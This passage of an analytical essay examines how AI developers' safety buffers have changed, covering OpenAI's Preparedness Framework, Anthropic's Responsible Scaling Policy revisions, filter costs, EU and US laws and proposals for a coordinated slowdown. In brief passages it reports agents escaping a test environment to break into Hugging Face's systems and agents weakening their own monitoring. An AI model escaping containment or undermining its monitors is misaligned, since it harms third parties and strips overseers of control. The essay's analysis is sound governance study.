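OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the rules cover. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as tests by human experts or a laboratory study. If the automated scores stay below levels set in advance, the group can decide that nothing more is necessary.

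Automation could explain much of the 26-fold cut in testing time from six months to one week. OpenAI also expects most releases to reuse safeguards that it has already tested, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But some dangers emerge only after people have spent weeks trying to provoke them, and faster computers do little to shorten that work. The framework's testing rules set no minimum length, so OpenAI can shorten testing without breaking them. Anthropic's policy at the time at least set a rough target of about a month for testing and the decision that follows.

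Outsiders can't easily check who does the testing either. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed its preparedness team, which forecasts and measures catastrophic risks, among the steps it had taken to honour its voluntary commitments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

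### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Scaling means making models more capable through more computing power or better training methods. The policy defined a series of AI safety levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

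The policy also set a numerical safety margin. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase. If the warning level is 100 units and the danger starts at 600, a model tested at 99 units would pass and could grow to 396 before the next test, still well below 600.

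Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". This was a form of slack, since a company that needs every month's income from new models cannot afford to stop. The policy did not let Anthropic lower its standards to match its rivals', and a footnote said that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception allowed Anthropic to loosen its standards in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI, and only in consultation with governments.

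Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then. These are the changes that bear most on its buffers.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Doubles the longest gap between tests to six months and drops the sixfold margin |
| March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring the level-3 security standard to cover sophisticated insiders |
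| February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to pause with conditional ones, and adds regular public reports on risk |
| April 2026 | Lets an outside trust request external reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Guarantees the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change. Its account of the 2024 changes (Anthropic, 2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and says that longer intervals would avoid rushed work. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet measure that margin with confidence. These are respectable reasons, and the original numbers may have been too precise for the science. But Alaska Airlines also had reasons for each longer maintenance interval, and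 both organisations closed the gap between rule and practice by changing the rule.

Anthropic had dropped the promise about finances by May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still commits the company to pause training if security falls short, but it mentions setting expectations with "internal stakeholders" instead of keeping money in reserve. In a new footnote, Anthropic argues that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, and so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The 2023 policy had rejected this reasoning. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

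Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out recommendations for all developers but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose influence. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that making promises alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

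The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor is about to develop a similarly capable model. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with similarly capable models has good safeguards, which Anthropic must then match. Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival, when delay would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it has not promised to.

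A lone pause also does the least good in that case, so Anthropic's argument has force. But every developer can make the same argument at the same time by pointing at the others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but points out that it did not lower any existing safeguard. So far the company has given up only protection it would have needed later.

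### OpenAI's rules and its rivals

Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

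These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's footnote of the same spring, which set no such floor. But the floor depends on the rival's safeguards, so if the rival has almost none, meeting it requires very little. The test of overall risk is also flawed, because each adjustment starts from the risk level left by earlier ones. Ten small adjustments that each raise the risk by 5%, whether by one company or several, would raise it by 63% in total.

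Fortune (2025) reported a second loosening. OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium risk", but now it would release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Part of this change comes from how OpenAI scores risk. The old rules scored a model's risk after safeguards, while the new ones mainly grade what the model can do before safeguards, so a model that counts as "high" now might have scored "medium" before.

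*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, that the framework binds the company to very little. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI calls the framework "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own policy. Each company can rewrite its own rules at any time, whereas no airline can amend the 45-minute fuel reserve.

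Events in summer 2026 tested the framework. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was also developing Astra, a model with unusual skill at hacking. Under the framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the "Critical" level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might have reached that level, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating.

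The rules were still changing when the model they were meant for arrived. But OpenAI did hold back. It paused some of its most advanced training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and expanded its monitoring of what models write while they reason. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A company that cared only about speed would not have accepted that overhead. It is less clear whether OpenAI will keep the monitoring after two years without an incident.

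### Safeguards that companies kept or made cheaper

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

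The restriction lasted about two months and delayed sales, so it was a real buffer. But if rivals were following the trend, Anthropic could wait two months and still be five months ahead. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay in that situation, and the restriction is little evidence of what it would do with a rival two weeks behind.

Misuse filters are better evidence that a buffer can survive competition. These are small AI models that check conversations and block help with, for example, biological weapons. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. In January 2026 it reported about 1% for the next version. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the filters would add about $10 million instead of $237 million. Much of the saving comes from checking in two stages, as Claude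 Code's auto mode does.

Toyota similarly made large stocks unnecessary by learning to change over its presses faster. Cost pressure gave Anthropic a reason to improve the filter as well as a reason to drop it, and dropping a filter that costs 1% would save little. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring is close to what the filters cost at first, so engineers may be able to cut that too. They will have to make sure that the cheaper version still catches as much. It will also have to withstand interference from the systems it monitors, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring while doing routine work.

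### Legal duties, on time and late

A law can bind all competitors, which no company's policy can do. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and for AI in products such as medical devices. It requires their makers to manage risks, keep records and allow a person to oversee the system. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

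The European Commission, which proposed the delay, argued that the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to prove they met requirements before anyone had written down how. Supporters also wanted to reduce the burden on European companies competing with American and Chinese ones. Civil-society groups replied that people would go unprotected for longer and that the delay rewarded firms that had not prepared. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly, so a later start exempts more systems.

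Late standards are a good reason for postponing the duties, and the new fixed dates limit further delays. But the same argument could be used again in 2027 if the standards are still late. The duties also had few defenders with experience of them because, like the pump the Zeebrugge ferry never had, they were not yet in place, and nobody had seen them prevent harm.

Other European rules arrived on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires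 them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

These laws make it harder to abandon a framework quietly. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices match the Californian and European rules. But the state laws mostly let companies choose the safeguards in their frameworks, so a developer can publish a weaker framework and still comply. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours.

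### Three disasters as a guide to AI laboratories

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Emilio Barkett and three co-authors argue that AI laboratories are drifting as organisations did before earlier disasters. They look for four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and overseers who lose their independence.

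The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals in its boosters failed in the cold. Engineers had documented damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next approval easier. By the night before the launch, the people urging delay had to prove that launching was unsafe. At Three Mile Island, staff had long handled small faults with informal fixes that nobody analysed, so word of them did not reach people who could act. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software relying on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

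Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at once in AI laboratories. Companies race to release. They treat good test scores and earlier releases without incident as proof of safety. Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products came before safety. And the laboratories write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. This last comparison is the strongest, because anyone can check it against the published policies. At OpenAI, for example, the company's leaders decide whether it has met its own rules.

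Three disasters cannot show how likely such an outcome is. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say the cases establish how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". They also support their argument with a review of 33 studies that found these mechanisms in every industry it examined, including aviation, rail and nuclear power. But if the mechanisms are present in industries that rarely have disasters, finding them at an AI company tells us little about whether it will have one.

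The comparison with NASA is also imperfect. Engineers could take a seal out of a booster and measure the damage, but nobody can inspect a model's intentions that way. Anthropic publishes each change to its standard and the reasons for it, whereas NASA's standard slipped without anyone announcing a new one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough.

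They propose a useful test. If companies are learning, their policies should change when new safety information appears. If they are normalising risk, their policies should loosen when competitors act. The record is mixed. Anthropic's changes of October 2024 followed a year of experience with its own tests, although they loosened the rules. Its rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's clause about rivals were explicitly about competitors. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed a break-in and a worrying test result, and it tightened the rules. The test has to be applied carefully because rivals release models so often that almost any revision will closely follow a release, and because the companies themselves supply the reasons for their revisions.

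### Slowing down together

Every developer might prefer that all of them spend longer on safety, and still hurry because the others do. Suppose two companies each release a new generation of models every 180 days, and one of them decides to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next. After two years, its rival has finished four generations, while the careful company is still working on its third. If both wait, neither falls behind the other. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

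In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

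The proposed wait shares several features with buffers that have lasted. It would bind every American developer, it is a simple number of days, and somebody other than the developer would enforce it. But it would be hard to decide when the wait starts. A stock exchange can measure a 7% fall in an index, whereas someone would have to judge whether an AI system is "much stronger". Anthropic has more than once rewritten its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A developer that wanted to avoid the wait could release many small improvements instead of one large one. The law would also not apply to laboratories in China.

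*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove at each new level of capability that their safeguards work before they go further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively. Its proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

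David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies help write rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. It would carry more weight against a law that covered every developer, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for inspectors much more easily than a start-up can. But New York exempts developers below $500 million in revenue, and a wait that applied only to the strongest models would fall mainly on the companies asking for it.

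Slowing down without a law is legally risky for AI developers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Agreements between rivals to delay better products raise concerns under competition law because customers lose and the companies save money. Judges would have to consider whether a delay was for safety, profit or both. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

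A statute would largely avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress had passed none of them.
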